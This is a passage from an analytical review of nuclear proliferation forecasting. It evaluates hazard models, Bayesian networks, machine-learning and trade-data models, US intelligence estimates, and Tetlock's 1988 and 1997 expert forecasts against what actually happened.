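No new state had tested a weapon by the end of 2025. A 40% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.16, but a single outcome to which the model gave a 60% chance is weak evidence of its accuracy. Nobody can score the forecast for 2093 for a long time. Graves and Samuelson ran their model forward from 2020 and did not report fitting it to an earlier period and scoring it on a later one.

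A rough version of that check starts in March 1970, when the NPT came into force. By then, four states had followed the United States in 24.6 years, or one every 6.2 years. Extending that rate to 2020 would have given a forecast of eight more, twice the actual four. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of four or fewer would have been about 9%. With so few events, the overestimate could still have been luck.

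Even a good forecast of this kind can't identify the next nuclear state. Wikiversity cites an estimate that another thirty-two states had enough fissile material for a bomb in 2003. If those states had equal chances, the 40% overall would mean about 1.6% for each over the five years. The list also left out Iran, the state that most worried forecasters in 2020, because it did not yet have enough material.

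### Hazard models and regressions

To say which state is likely to be next, a model has to use information about states. Singh and Way's hazard models do this by starting with a baseline chance of entering a stage and multiplying it up or down for each state. In a common form,

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 x_{1} + \beta_2 x_{2} + \cdots),$$

where $h_i(t)$ is state $i$'s chance of entering the stage in year $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the baseline, and each $x$ is a predictor. If a rivalry has a coefficient $\beta$ of 1.1, a state with a rival is about three times as likely to enter the stage as an otherwise identical state without one.

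Singh and Way's predictors include wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, military disputes, alliances with a great power, democracy and trade. They found that states were more likely to seek the bomb if they faced external threats, and less likely if they had a great-power protector or were well integrated into the world economy. Jo and Gartzke used regressions to model having a program separately from possessing a weapon. They found that security concerns and technology helped explain which states had programs, and that NPT members were less likely to start one.

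States that don't want nuclear weapons are more willing to join the NPT, so membership may have little effect of its own. A forecaster can still use membership as a sign of a state's intentions, at least until states that have changed their minds begin to leave.

The probability that a state will start a nuclear program can be low even when a strong predictor is present. Jo and Gartzke's twenty-one programs in 8,278 country-years imply that a state starts one in roughly 0.25% of years. If some condition tripled that rate, the chance would be about 0.8% a year and 7% over ten years, so a forecaster would still be right to expect no program, even if researchers were quite sure that the condition matters.

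The 7% figure also rests on the assumption that nothing changes for ten years. A hazard model needs next year's predictors to forecast the year after, so a forecaster has to guess them or hold them constant. A forecaster who held the 1985 data constant would have assumed that the Soviet Union still protected North Korea in 1995. She would also have had no rows for Belarus, Kazakhstan or Ukraine, which were not yet independent in 1985. A one-year test doesn't show how much such mistakes reduce accuracy, because alliances rarely change from one year to the next.

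One hazard model, in *Forecasting nuclear weapons proliferation* (Tago and Singer, 2014), had forecasting as its stated purpose. The chapter appeared in a book on prediction in science, economics and politics, and its published abstract describes the whole book without giving any results or test for the model. The model therefore can't be counted as evidence for any horizon.

### A network built on expert judgment

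In *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity* (2011), Coles, Dalton and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), working for the US Department of Energy, wanted to know whether politics adds anything to a technical assessment. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the factors feeding into it. They began with two main factors, motivation and nuclear capability, and later added the strength of international efforts to stop proliferation. Experts at the laboratory supplied the probabilities.

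An example with invented numbers shows how such a network works. Suppose that 20% of states are highly motivated, 30% are highly capable, and the two are unrelated. A state with both has a 50% chance of having a program, a state with only motivation has a 5% chance, a state with only capability has a 1% chance, and a state with neither has a 0% chance.

| What the analyst knows about a state | Chance that it has a program |
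|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| It is highly capable | 11% |
| It is highly motivated | 19% |
| Both | 50% |

In the PNNL study, Coles and colleagues assembled data on more than 150 countries from 1939 to 2000 and compared the network's predictions with Singh and Way's stages. Technical and social factors together predicted a state's stage better than either did alone. This fits Miller's finding that civilian nuclear programs rarely lead to weapons.

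Coles and colleagues call their test "back-casting". Its horizon is zero because they predicted a state's stage in a past year from inputs for that same year. For Pakistan in 1975, the network would use Pakistan's circumstances in 1975, three years into its program. The test can show that an analyst should look at politics as well as reactors, but not that the network would have given a warning in 1970.

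Hindsight may also have influenced the experts' probabilities, which they supplied around 2010, when they knew which states had built weapons. Coles and colleagues admit that the network is not perfectly calibrated and suggest adjusting its probabilities so that its results better match the historical record. That would improve the back-casts, but the record could then no longer serve as an independent test.

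They also acknowledge that the network is a snapshot and leaves out feedback, such as other countries' efforts to stop a state that seems to want a bomb. They sketch a different model that would include this feedback. The omission matters a great deal for a ten-year forecast, because other countries put pressure on states that look dangerous.

### Bell's test of thirty-one predictors

By the mid-2010s, political scientists had proposed dozens of causes of proliferation. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to test thirty-one variables that earlier studies had found significant.

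Extreme bounds analysis tests whether a finding holds when the model includes different control variables. A researcher estimates the effect of one variable many times, each time with a different combination of the others as controls. With thirty other variables, there are 4,060 ways to choose three controls. The finding is robust if the estimated effect keeps its sign and stays clearly different from zero in nearly all of these combinations. If it holds only with certain controls, the original result may have depended on which ones the researcher happened to choose.

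Cross-validation tests prediction more directly. The researcher sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the outcomes in the part set aside. She repeats this until every part has been predicted. A variable is useful if including it improves the predictions. A variable can look significant in the full data and still make these predictions worse, because the model has been fitted partly to chance patterns in the cases used to fit it.

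A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each built from a random sample of the cases and variables. One tree might first divide states by whether they have a nuclear-armed rival, and then by wealth. Researchers can measure how much a variable contributes by scrambling its values and seeing how far accuracy falls. A forest can detect combinations of variables that a standard regression would miss, such as wealth raising the risk only among states with enemies.

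Bell found that only a minority of the thirty-one variables strongly explained the pattern of proliferation, and that even fewer improved predictions. He concludes that the findings of the quantitative literature are more tentative than scholars usually think. His result supports Montgomery and Sagan's complaint that researchers had done too few robustness tests. It also gives some statistical support to Krepon's 2011 claim that experts do not need academic theories to know where to look for new cases.

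Bell's result is discouraging for forecasters, but it doesn't show that proliferation is unpredictable. With so few events, a variable that matters could easily fail to improve predictions. Many of the variables also overlap, so adding a state's military disputes to a model that already includes its rivalries may contribute little, even though either would be useful alone. Bell's abstract gives no forecasting horizon, and a variable that adds nothing to a one-year forecast might still help over ten years, or the reverse.

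### Triggers for starting a program

Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation: High Reliability Forecasting Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, aimed to build a model that predicts proliferation. They used statistical learning methods and judged theories of proliferation by how well they predicted cases outside the data used to fit them. They also looked for "triggers", the conditions under which a state with latent nuclear capacity is most likely to start a full weapons program. They thought finding these triggers was increasingly important because more states were acquiring dual-use technology without committing to a weapon.

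The intended uses listed in the project's 2015 summary include action against suppliers, interdiction of nuclear trade, intelligence collection and even "credible military action against countries of concern". A government would need to know how often a model gives false alarms before using it to choose targets. The abstract of the 2016 report gives no false-alarm rate, accuracy score or horizon.

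According to a later paper by Kim and colleagues, *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling* (2023), Kaplow and Gartzke's main finding is that having a nuclear-armed rival is the strongest predictor of a move from latency to nuclear weapons status. Kaplow and Gartzke's own abstract instead describes a move from latency to a weapons program. A model that predicts which states will start a program would give years more warning than one that predicts which will finish a weapon.

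Having a nuclear-armed rival is also an unreliable predictor of when, or whether, a country will start a weapons program. India's program started in 1964 by Jo and Gartzke's dating, the same year China tested its first bomb. But Pakistan's started in 1972, before India's first nuclear test. Japan has for decades had the technology to build a weapon and nuclear-armed neighbors it regards as threats, yet it has not started a program. The American security guarantee may explain this, in which case a forecast for Japan would depend on whether the guarantee lasts.

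A lasting rivalry like this one is better for ranking states by their risk over twenty years than for predicting the exact year, so it may be more useful for a long forecast than the word "trigger" suggests. Kaplow and Gartzke's out-of-sample approach is the right one for either purpose, but we can't tell from the result we have how far ahead it works.

### Neural networks

Kim and colleagues read Bell's result as a reason to try a more flexible method. Their model is a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights to fit known answers. Kim and Yim described a preliminary version in 2021 in *Examination on Deep Learning Approach to Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling*. They used data on thirty countries that had all at least explored nuclear weapons, trained the network on a random 80% of the 1,511 country-years, and reported an average accuracy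 of 82% on the rest.

The full version covers 119 countries from 1945 to 2000, or 4,587 country-years, and uses forty-one features, including income, rivalries, treaty membership, fuel-cycle facilities and measures of how closely a country's nuclear researchers work together. For each country-year, the network estimates the probability of each of four stages (no interest, exploring, pursuing and acquiring), and Bleek's chronology supplies the correct answer. Kim and colleagues removed states from the data after they acquired a weapon, so predicting that the United States would still be nuclear in 1990 doesn't improve the network's score. They mention no lag between features and stage when describing the data.

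They divided the country-years at random into 60% for training, 20% for choosing the best version of the network, and 20% for testing. Accuracy on the test data was over 90%. In a further comparison that divided the data five ways, the network averaged 95.5%, about 8 percentage points better than a standard multinomial regression. They conclude that the published predictors are suitable after all, and that earlier researchers had not used a powerful enough method.

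Copying each state's label from the year before would probably beat the network's 95.5% accuracy. By Bleek's counts, states first entered a stage of exploring, pursuing or acquiring a weapon at most fifty-eight times. Including the times states gave up or tried again, the labels probably change about a hundred times in the 4,587 country-years. Copying would then be right about 98% of the time, and even with two hundred changes it would do as well as the network.

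The network is not given the previous year's label, so its task is harder than copying that label. But with a random split, its training data often include the same country in the years just before and after the one it has to classify, and a forecaster never has data from the year after. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that classifying North Korea in 1982 is not demanding for a network trained on North Korea in 1981 and 1983.

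They also report precision, the share of the network's predictions of a stage that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high. Apart from acquisition, the network did worst on exploring, with an F1 of about 74%. Kim and colleagues point out that a state quietly considering a weapon can look just like one building up a civilian industry, and that its leaders may not know when they have moved from one to the other. The data contain only about nine acquisitions, so a random fifth would contain about two, which is too few to show much about how well the network would predict the next one.

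Kim and colleagues ran a better test on North Korea and Iran by leaving each country out of training entirely, then having the network classify its whole history. The network's dates for North Korea's pursuit of a weapon were similar to those from Bleek and from Jo and Gartzke. The network missed the exploration that Bleek places in the 1960s and 1970s, except for a single peak in 1975, when North Korea asked China for help with a weapon.

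Kim and colleagues trained the network on Bleek's dates, but for Iran its periods of pursuit were closer to Jo and Gartzke's. Jo and Gartzke have Iran pursuing nuclear weapons from 1974 to 1979 and again from 1984, while Bleek has it only exploring them from 1984 to 1988. Kim and colleagues suggest that the coders understood the same secret activity differently. That is quite possible, but a model also has a better chance of matching at least one chronology when two respected ones disagree.

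This test shows that the network can recognize a weapons program in a country left out of its training data. That might be useful to an inspector who suspects a secret program. The result isn't a forecast, because the network classified North Korea in 1985 from its circumstances that same year, and the training data included other countries' histories up to 2000. To test a ten-year horizon, the researchers would have had to train the network on data up to 1975 and use it to predict 1985.

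### Trade data and the claim of early warning

Newer models add trade records, which might reveal a program while a government is still buying equipment. Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, combined international trade data with other measures of supply and demand, and found that the trade data helped predict proliferation risk. Their most important item was a customs category they describe as explosives for signaling, followed by certain inorganic bases and a type of pump. Nuclear reactors and their parts ranked lower, behind stainless steel products and plastic tubes.

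Some of these goods have plausible uses in a weapons program, and a buyer hiding one may well prefer ordinary-looking products. But the international customs system has more than five thousand detailed categories, and very few states have run weapons programs in the years it covers, so some goods will match the programs by chance. Countries with large mining industries also commonly buy explosives and pumps. A convincing test would fix the list of goods now and check whether it identifies later programs. The abstract includes neither a forecast horizon nor the method used to separate training data from test data.

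Only one of the recent models has a published claim about how early it gives warning. *Investigation of a data-driven hybrid machine learning model for nuclear proliferation risk* (2026), from the Korean university KAIST, covers 148 countries from 1939 to 2012. The researchers turn the stages of proliferation into a risk score between 0 and 1, based on classifications by Bleek and Narang. They then train a set of decision trees on rolling windows of years to estimate each state's score from political, economic and trade data. A second method identifies years in which a state departs unusually far from its expected score. A final model combines the two and gives each state a yearly probability of an alarm.

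They report a mean lead time of 1.14 years before historical proliferation events, an event F1 of 0.65, and an AUC of 0.99. The abstract does not define lead time or identify the events and states covered. The definition matters because an alarm one year before a state starts a program would be a considerable achievement, while an alarm one year before it completes a weapon might come ten years after the program began.

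The average lead time alone isn't enough to judge how useful the warnings were. A model that gave six warnings one year ahead and one warning two years ahead would have a mean lead time of 1.14 years. So would a model that gave six warnings in the same year as the event and one eight years ahead. A government would much prefer the first record, because six of the warnings in the second came too late to act on. The average may also leave out events that the model missed.

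The abstract doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, but the F1 sets limits on it. If the KAIST researchers used the usual definition, with $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.65.$$

The model could have caught every event with 48% of its alarms correct, or caught 48% of events with no false alarms. If its precision and recall were equal, both would be 65%, meaning that about a third of its alarms were false and it missed about a third of events. That would be a respectable result for such rare events, provided that the model had no information from later years.

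The AUC of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because events are so rare. With 148 countries over seventy-four years, there could be more than ten thousand country-years, nearly all without an event. If there were fifty events and ten thousand other country-years, a model that raised an alarm for 80% of the events and 1% of the rest would give forty correct alarms and a hundred false ones. A high AUC could also come mostly from easy comparisons, such as Pakistan with Luxembourg.

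Rolling windows are better than a random split if each window ends before the year the model has to predict. The abstract doesn't say whether they do, or whether the researchers used only earlier years to fit the final model, which turns the scores into alarms. Even a strict split by time would leave some hindsight in the labels, because Bleek published his chronology in 2017, using evidence that took decades to emerge. A modeller working in 1980 would have had worse data, since she would not have known about every program he lists for the 1970s.

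The KAIST researchers also report that after 1995 the most important predictors shifted toward trade related to uranium centrifuges. They found this with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Independent evidence also suggests such a shift, since Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Libya in the 1990s and also supplied Iran and North Korea. But smugglers don't usually declare centrifuge parts as such, so customs data may not show the shift.

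The shift may also be an artifact of the trade records. The model uses customs codes from a system that came into force in 1988 and that countries adopted gradually. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, every acquisition except North Korea's had happened by the end of that year. Researchers can convert older trade records to the new codes, but they lose detail. A model can't give much weight to centrifuge-related trade in years with little or no data on it, so trade would seem to become more important in the 1990s even if nothing about proliferation had changed. The KAIST team could check whether the shift remains when they use only trade categories that exist for the whole period.

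Trade data have a clearer record in a narrower task, finding companies involved in high-risk nuclear trade. *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the research group C4ADS used machine learning on public records to do this. During the study, the US government added at least ten of the entities they had identified to an export control list. We can check such a result within months, but we would need to know how many entities they flagged to judge their accuracy. The result also concerns companies that are already trading, so it is little help in predicting which government will want a bomb in ten years.

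*Development of a Visualization Platform for Assessing Nuclear Proliferation Risks* (Kwon, 2025) presents a platform at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute that automatically collects open-source data and analyzes it with deep learning. If its operators saved dated assessments, other researchers could later score them without worrying about hindsight.

### The longest tests

The table gives the test behind each model, with the horizon at which its makers tested it.

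| Model | What it predicts | Test | Horizon tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves and Samuelson | Number of new nuclear states | Run forward from 2020 | None (forecasts to 2093) |
| Singh and Way; Jo and Gartzke | A state's stage or entry into it | Fitted to past data | Usually a one-year lag |
| Tago and Singer | Proliferation, with a hazard model | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| Coles and colleagues | A state's current stage | Comparison with Singh and Way's stages | None (same-year data) |
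| Bell | Proliferation, from 31 published variables | Cross-validation and two other methods | Not in the abstract |
| Kaplow and Gartzke | Move from latency to a program | Out-of-sample | Not in the abstract |
| Kim and colleagues | A state's current stage | Random split; two countries left out | None (no lag described) |
| Lee and colleagues | Proliferation risk | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
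| KAIST early-warning model | Yearly alarms | Rolling windows | Mean lead time of 1.14 years |

The published results give a government no good reason to trust any of these models' probabilities for a particular state five or ten years from now. A model that hasn't been tested that far ahead could still predict well, though. Some predictors, such as rivalries and fuel-cycle plants, change slowly enough that a model using them might do almost as well at five years as at one.

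## How well government intelligence predicted other states' weapons programs

Researchers have mostly tested their statistical models on forecasts about a year ahead, but American intelligence analysts were already writing ten-year forecasts of proliferation in 1957. They wrote them in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which give the president and senior officials the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) scored the assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions in NIEs from 1957 to 1966. Of the 199 assessments he could test, nearly 80% were right.

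### From words to probabilities

An official who once tried to score the intelligence estimates on all subjects wrote in a CIA essay that doing so "proved to be impossible". He reckoned that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgments. Miller made the task manageable by scoring only judgments about nuclear intentions, but he still needed a probability, a deadline and an outcome for each one.

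The analysts wrote in phrases such as "almost certainly" and "better than even", which Miller turned into numbers. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, the most common values were 75% (50 judgments), 100% (45), 0% (36) and 20% (28). He left out another 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because they used words like "could", "might" or "possibly", which no outcome can contradict. For example, the CIA's 1957 memorandum *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* says that Canada could produce a weapon within a year of deciding to, and that Sweden could produce one in 1961. Neither country ever built one, but that doesn't contradict the memorandum's claims about what they could do.

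Miller gave each judgment a ten-year deadline unless the analysts had been more specific, because they were told to look a decade ahead. For outcomes, he used Singh and Way's dates for when states pursued a weapon, then repeated the analysis with Bleek's. A judgment counts as right if the analysts gave the event more than a 50% chance and it happened, or less than 50% and it didn't.

In January 1966 the analysts expected India to produce a weapon within a few years, and India tested a device in 1974. Yusuf calls this estimate correct, but according to the archive's summary of *The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (1966), it overestimated the likelihood of an Indian bomb. Yusuf is right if the event being predicted is having a weapons program within ten years, but the archive is right if the event is having a weapon within a few years.

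Some of the 199 judgments concern what a government wanted at the time, so they are not forecasts. When Miller controlled for other differences, judgments about the future were about 9 percentage points less accurate than judgments about the present, a gap that could be due to chance. More precise judgments, with a time frame narrower than the usual ten years, were 34 percentage points less likely to be right.

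### Fewer false alarms

Intelligence analysts predicted other states' weapons programs poorly in the 1950s and well in the 1960s. By Bleek's dates, 48.9% of their judgments from 1957–58 were right, compared with 82.7% of those from 1960–66. Their Brier score fell from 0.381 to 0.147. Giving every event a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is better than the analysts did in the 1950s.

The rise is similar with Singh and Way's dates, from 49% to 87%. The counts in the next table use those dates and are calculated from percentages in Miller's appendix.

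| Judgment and outcome | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pursuit, and it happened | 14 | 43 |
| Expected pursuit, and it didn't happen | 18 | 8 |
| Expected no pursuit, and there was none | 7 | 92 |
| Expected no pursuit, but it happened | 4 | 13 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When a state did not pursue a weapon, analysts had wrongly predicted that it would in 18 of 25 cases in the 1950s, but in only 8 of 100 in the 1960s. When a state did pursue one, they were right about as often in both decades, 78% of the time in the 1950s and 77% in the 1960s.

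Always answering "no" would have been correct 58% of the time in the first period and 64% in the second. The analysts were less accurate than that in the 1950s and about 22 percentage points more accurate in the 1960s.

Their calibration improved as well. Of the judgments that Miller coded as certain, 43% came true in 1957–58 and 94% in 1960–66.

The effective sample is smaller than the number of judgments, because many of them concern the same countries. Seven countries account for more than half of the judgments, with twenty each for West Germany and Japan. An analyst who changed her mind about Japan in 1960 and kept her new view could have been right in five estimates in a row, but those would not be five independent successes.

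### Learning or easier questions

Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early failures, and there is good evidence that they looked for those failures. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) describes a post-mortem of the 1958 estimate, written that October by the board that approved the estimates. The board found the sources on French plans inadequate and wanted more reporting from embassies, the military and the CIA. The CIA also wrote a "validity study" of the same estimate in 1960.

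The gains were largest where this effort was concentrated. For countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958, accuracy rose by 70 percentage points after adjusting for control variables, compared with a statistically insignificant 14 points for the others. The Brier score for the targets fell from 0.520 to 0.065. Forecasting only the base rate for each period would have scored 0.243 and then 0.230, so the analysts' skill relative to that baseline rose from −114% to 72%.

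Miller still finds a 43-point rise in accuracy when comparing each country with itself, which suggests that the improvement did not come merely from later estimates covering more countries that were never going to build a bomb. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each, and they did significantly better on all seven in the 1960s. Vaguer judgments do not explain the improvement either, since the share that could not be tested was slightly higher in the 1950s.

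Better satellites don't explain the improvement in accuracy well. The Corona satellites began flying in 1959, but the nuclear programs they photographed were mainly in places like China, India and Israel. The estimates improved most for Japan and America's allies in Europe. New people are not an obvious explanation either. The board supervising the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958, yet accuracy rose from 56% to 92%.

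These checks don't entirely rule out the possibility that the questions got easier, because a question about the same country can get easier with time. By 1960 the analysts had watched Japan and West Germany for three more years without seeing a weapons program. They also believed by then that China had almost certainly started one, so they no longer had to predict its decision. And their judgments about the target countries had the most room to improve because they had started out so poor.

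Learning still best explains the timing. The analysts corrected a mistake soon after reviewing it, and Miller, who checked a 1974 estimate, found that 89% of its judgments were right. But they may have learned a fairly narrow lesson, that a rich country able to build a bomb might well not want one.

The analysts' reasons were mostly good too. Miller compared them with later histories and found, for instance, that the analysts correctly expected West Germany to consider a bomb if it doubted American protection, and to hold back for fear of the Soviet response. But they gave too much weight to treaties, and in 1960 and 1961 they didn't mention American opposition.

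### A longer record of pessimism

Yusuf's survey, which covers more than sixty years, found that most forecasts were too pessimistic, predicting faster proliferation than occurred. Outside experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. The survey does not score probabilities. The table gives four of his examples, with outcomes based on test dates or on Jo and Gartzke's dates.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
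|---|---|---|
| US intelligence: a Soviet bomb, most probably in mid-1953 | 1948 | Tested August 1949 |
| US intelligence: a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964 | 1960 | Tested October 1964 |
| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara: at least eight new nuclear powers possible within a decade | 1963 | Two by 1973 (China and Israel) |
| Leonard Beaton, a British expert: eight named states could go nuclear between 1975 and 1985 | 1966 | One by 1985 (South Africa) |

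Most forecasts predicted a first test too early, but US intelligence predicted the Soviet test too late and repeated that forecast five days before the test. The forecast for China was good, but the analysts didn't stick to it. In 1962 they thought the test might come several years after 1963.

In his memorandum to President Kennedy, McNamara distinguished countries that wanted a bomb from countries that were merely able to build one. Kennedy did not make this distinction a month later, when he told reporters that there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s.

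Beaton had been optimistic. In 1962 he and John Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep countries from building nuclear weapons, and they expected India, Sweden, Israel and Canada to continue abstaining. They were right about Sweden and Canada. After China's test Beaton overcorrected and became far more pessimistic. Of the eight countries he then named, only South Africa and Pakistan ever built a weapon, and Pakistan did so two years after his deadline.

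Yusuf also notes that every state that got the bomb had appeared on lists of suspects, but the lists were so long that this is less impressive than it sounds. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, sorted twenty-six countries by their capacity to build nuclear weapons and left out Israel, which already had a program.

Capability was a poor guide to which countries would build nuclear weapons. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, from 1961, rates fourteen countries' nuclear resources in a table, with up to three crosses in each of four columns. Canada, which never built nuclear weapons, gets eleven crosses, while Israel, which is widely believed to have built them, gets three.

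Alexander Bollfrass, who has compared several countries' intelligence records, writes for Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This seems to contradict Yusuf, but Yusuf is mostly describing predictions of which states would go nuclear and how soon, while Bollfrass is describing how well agencies tracked the progress of particular programs. A government can expect too many programs and still underestimate the ones that exist. Miller counts thirteen missed pursuits and eight false alarms for the 1960s, which also leans toward underestimates, but by far less than ten to one.

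This record provides little evidence of how well outsiders can predict when they have to give probabilities. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) tests this on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997.

### Missed decisions and missed programs

Israel is the clearest case of failing to detect a program that already existed, and the estimates became less accurate as the program advanced. In a 1963 estimate published by the Wilson Center, analysts expected Israel to try to produce a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it. In October 1964, analysts thought that Israel had "not yet decided", according to a passage later made public and reported by the Deccan Herald. That December, the CIA wrote that Israel had probably decided against a bomb. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Israel's program was then nine years old and two years from producing a weapon.

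India's 1974 test involved both kinds of failure. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) follows the British and American assessments year by year. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct, but the same forecast over six years would have been wrong.

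The Americans did better at first. In August 1972 they put the chance that India would test in the next several years and call it a peaceful explosion at "roughly even". India did so in May 1974. The analysts had described the event well, though without saying it was likely. But they gave no warning just before the test, when they only had to notice the preparations. Their post-mortem attributed this to low priority and poor communication between intelligence collectors and analysts. Both the British and the Americans had also assumed that India would not use material from foreign-supplied reactors.

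More information did not reliably help agencies judge intent. Bollfrass finds that the American, British and West German agencies usually described India's and Argentina's current capabilities accurately, but had much more trouble predicting what those governments would do. After India's 1974 test, the Americans overcorrected and expected India to build an arsenal sooner than it did.

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and Yusuf found nobody who had forecast a test for that year. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, India had already been nuclear-armed for a decade, so the failure was in predicting a test, not acquisition. The Bharatiya Janata Party had taken office that March after promising in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, and it ordered the tests within weeks. An analyst in 1993 would have had to foresee an election result to predict the tests, but by April 1998 it would have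 been enough to take the manifesto seriously and watch the test site. US intelligence also failed to detect the preparations.

In the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had not restarted it. The forecast was based on a mistake about what Iraq was doing at the time, so its failure is weak evidence about whether analysts can forecast ten years ahead.

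The Iraq case complicates Miller's account of learning. In the late 1950s the agencies had been raising too many false alarms, and correcting that mistake made their estimates better. Before the 1991 war they badly underestimated Iraq's program, and analysts' wish not to be fooled again helped to produce a later false alarm.

The 2007 estimate on Iran was closer to the truth. The analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. The IAEA's 2015 conclusion that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009, broadly supports that judgment. But the analysts reached it four years after the halt, and as recently as 2005 they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

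### The ten-year horizon and the secret record

The estimates of the 1960s are evidence that analysts can predict, ten years ahead, whether a state will seek nuclear weapons. But most of their correct predictions were about states that never sought them, and many of their correct warnings were about states, such as China, that already had programs. Analysts had few chances to predict a new program. South Africa, Pakistan and South Korea all started programs in the early 1970s, but Miller counts only six testable judgments about these states, and three were right.

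He found two later estimates, from 1982 and 1985, but left them out because by then analysts looked only five years ahead by default. The published record therefore contains no scored test of intelligence estimates that look more than ten years ahead, and very little testing of ten-year estimates made after 1966.

Secrecy also distorts the available record. The CIA refused to release the 1957 estimate in the mid-1990s, then released all of it in 2001. It cut every reference to Israel from the 1960 estimate and withheld almost half of the October 1964 estimate, according to the National Security Archive. Israel was about to acquire a weapon, so the missing material could easily include some of the decade's most important correct and incorrect predictions.

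Most American estimates since the Cold War were still secret when Yusuf wrote in 2009. The public knows about the 2002 estimate on Iraq and the 2007 estimate on Iran because the government released their main findings during political disputes, so they are a poor sample for judging accuracy. A correct warning that led to quiet pressure on an ally might stay secret much longer. If American analysts wrote a ten-year forecast in early 2016, it can now be checked against events, but only by people with security clearances unless the government releases it.

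## Expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years

The longest published test of proliferation forecasts covers twenty-five years. In 1988 and again in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various states were to become declared nuclear powers. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The specialists beat both the generalists and the base rate at ten and twenty-five years.

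Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes Tetlock's earlier view that there is "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out", apart from the obvious and occasional lucky hits. The 1988 and 1997 forecasts were a small addition to his Expert Political Judgment project, which mostly asked about the next one to five years. In that project, specialists struggled to beat outsiders even in their own fields.

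### An hour of quick guesses

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997. Tetlock relied on their own accounts, without testing their knowledge, to separate proliferation experts from highly educated generalists. In 1988, he counted four as experts because they said that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, he asked participants to rate themselves on a five-point scale and to choose one of the top two points only if they had written on the subject. Eleven people chose one of those points and counted as experts.

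Each group judged twenty-one candidates. Nineteen were on both lists, including Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Sweden, Nigeria and any terrorist group. India and Israel were only on the 1988 list, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan only on the 1997 one. For each candidate, the forecasters estimated the probability that it would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and support the declaration with at least one verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each forecaster therefore gave sixty-three probabilities, which took most people about an hour.

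The experts had to choose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some complained that this was too coarse for such rare events, and Tetlock told them to write 0 if they thought the probability was closer to 0 than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all judgments in the study were zeros. The rounding makes little difference to the Brier scores. To keep the log scores finite, Tetlock and colleagues changed every 0 to 0.01 and every 1 to 0.99.

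Three candidates met the definition by 2022. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, and North Korea tested one in October 2006. But Jo and Gartzke count India and Pakistan as nuclear-armed by 1988, so the forecasters were predicting whether these two would test weapons and admit to having them. North Korea already had a program. No state in the study went from having no program to testing a bomb, so we can't use the results to judge whether anyone can foresee that a state will start a program.

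### Scores at each horizon

Each of the two lists had twenty-one countries, so there were forty-two questions at each horizon. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so their nuclear tests could count twice. The table gives the published Brier scores and the skill calculated from them.

| Horizon | Events among 42 questions | Base rate | Generalists | Experts | Generalists' skill | Experts' skill |
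|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −50% | about 0% |
| 10 years | 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 33% | 67% |
| 25 years | 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 20% | 50% |

Because of rounding, the experts' skill at five years could be anywhere from −8% to 35%. The range is narrower at ten years (59% to 71%) and at twenty-five years (48% to 57%).

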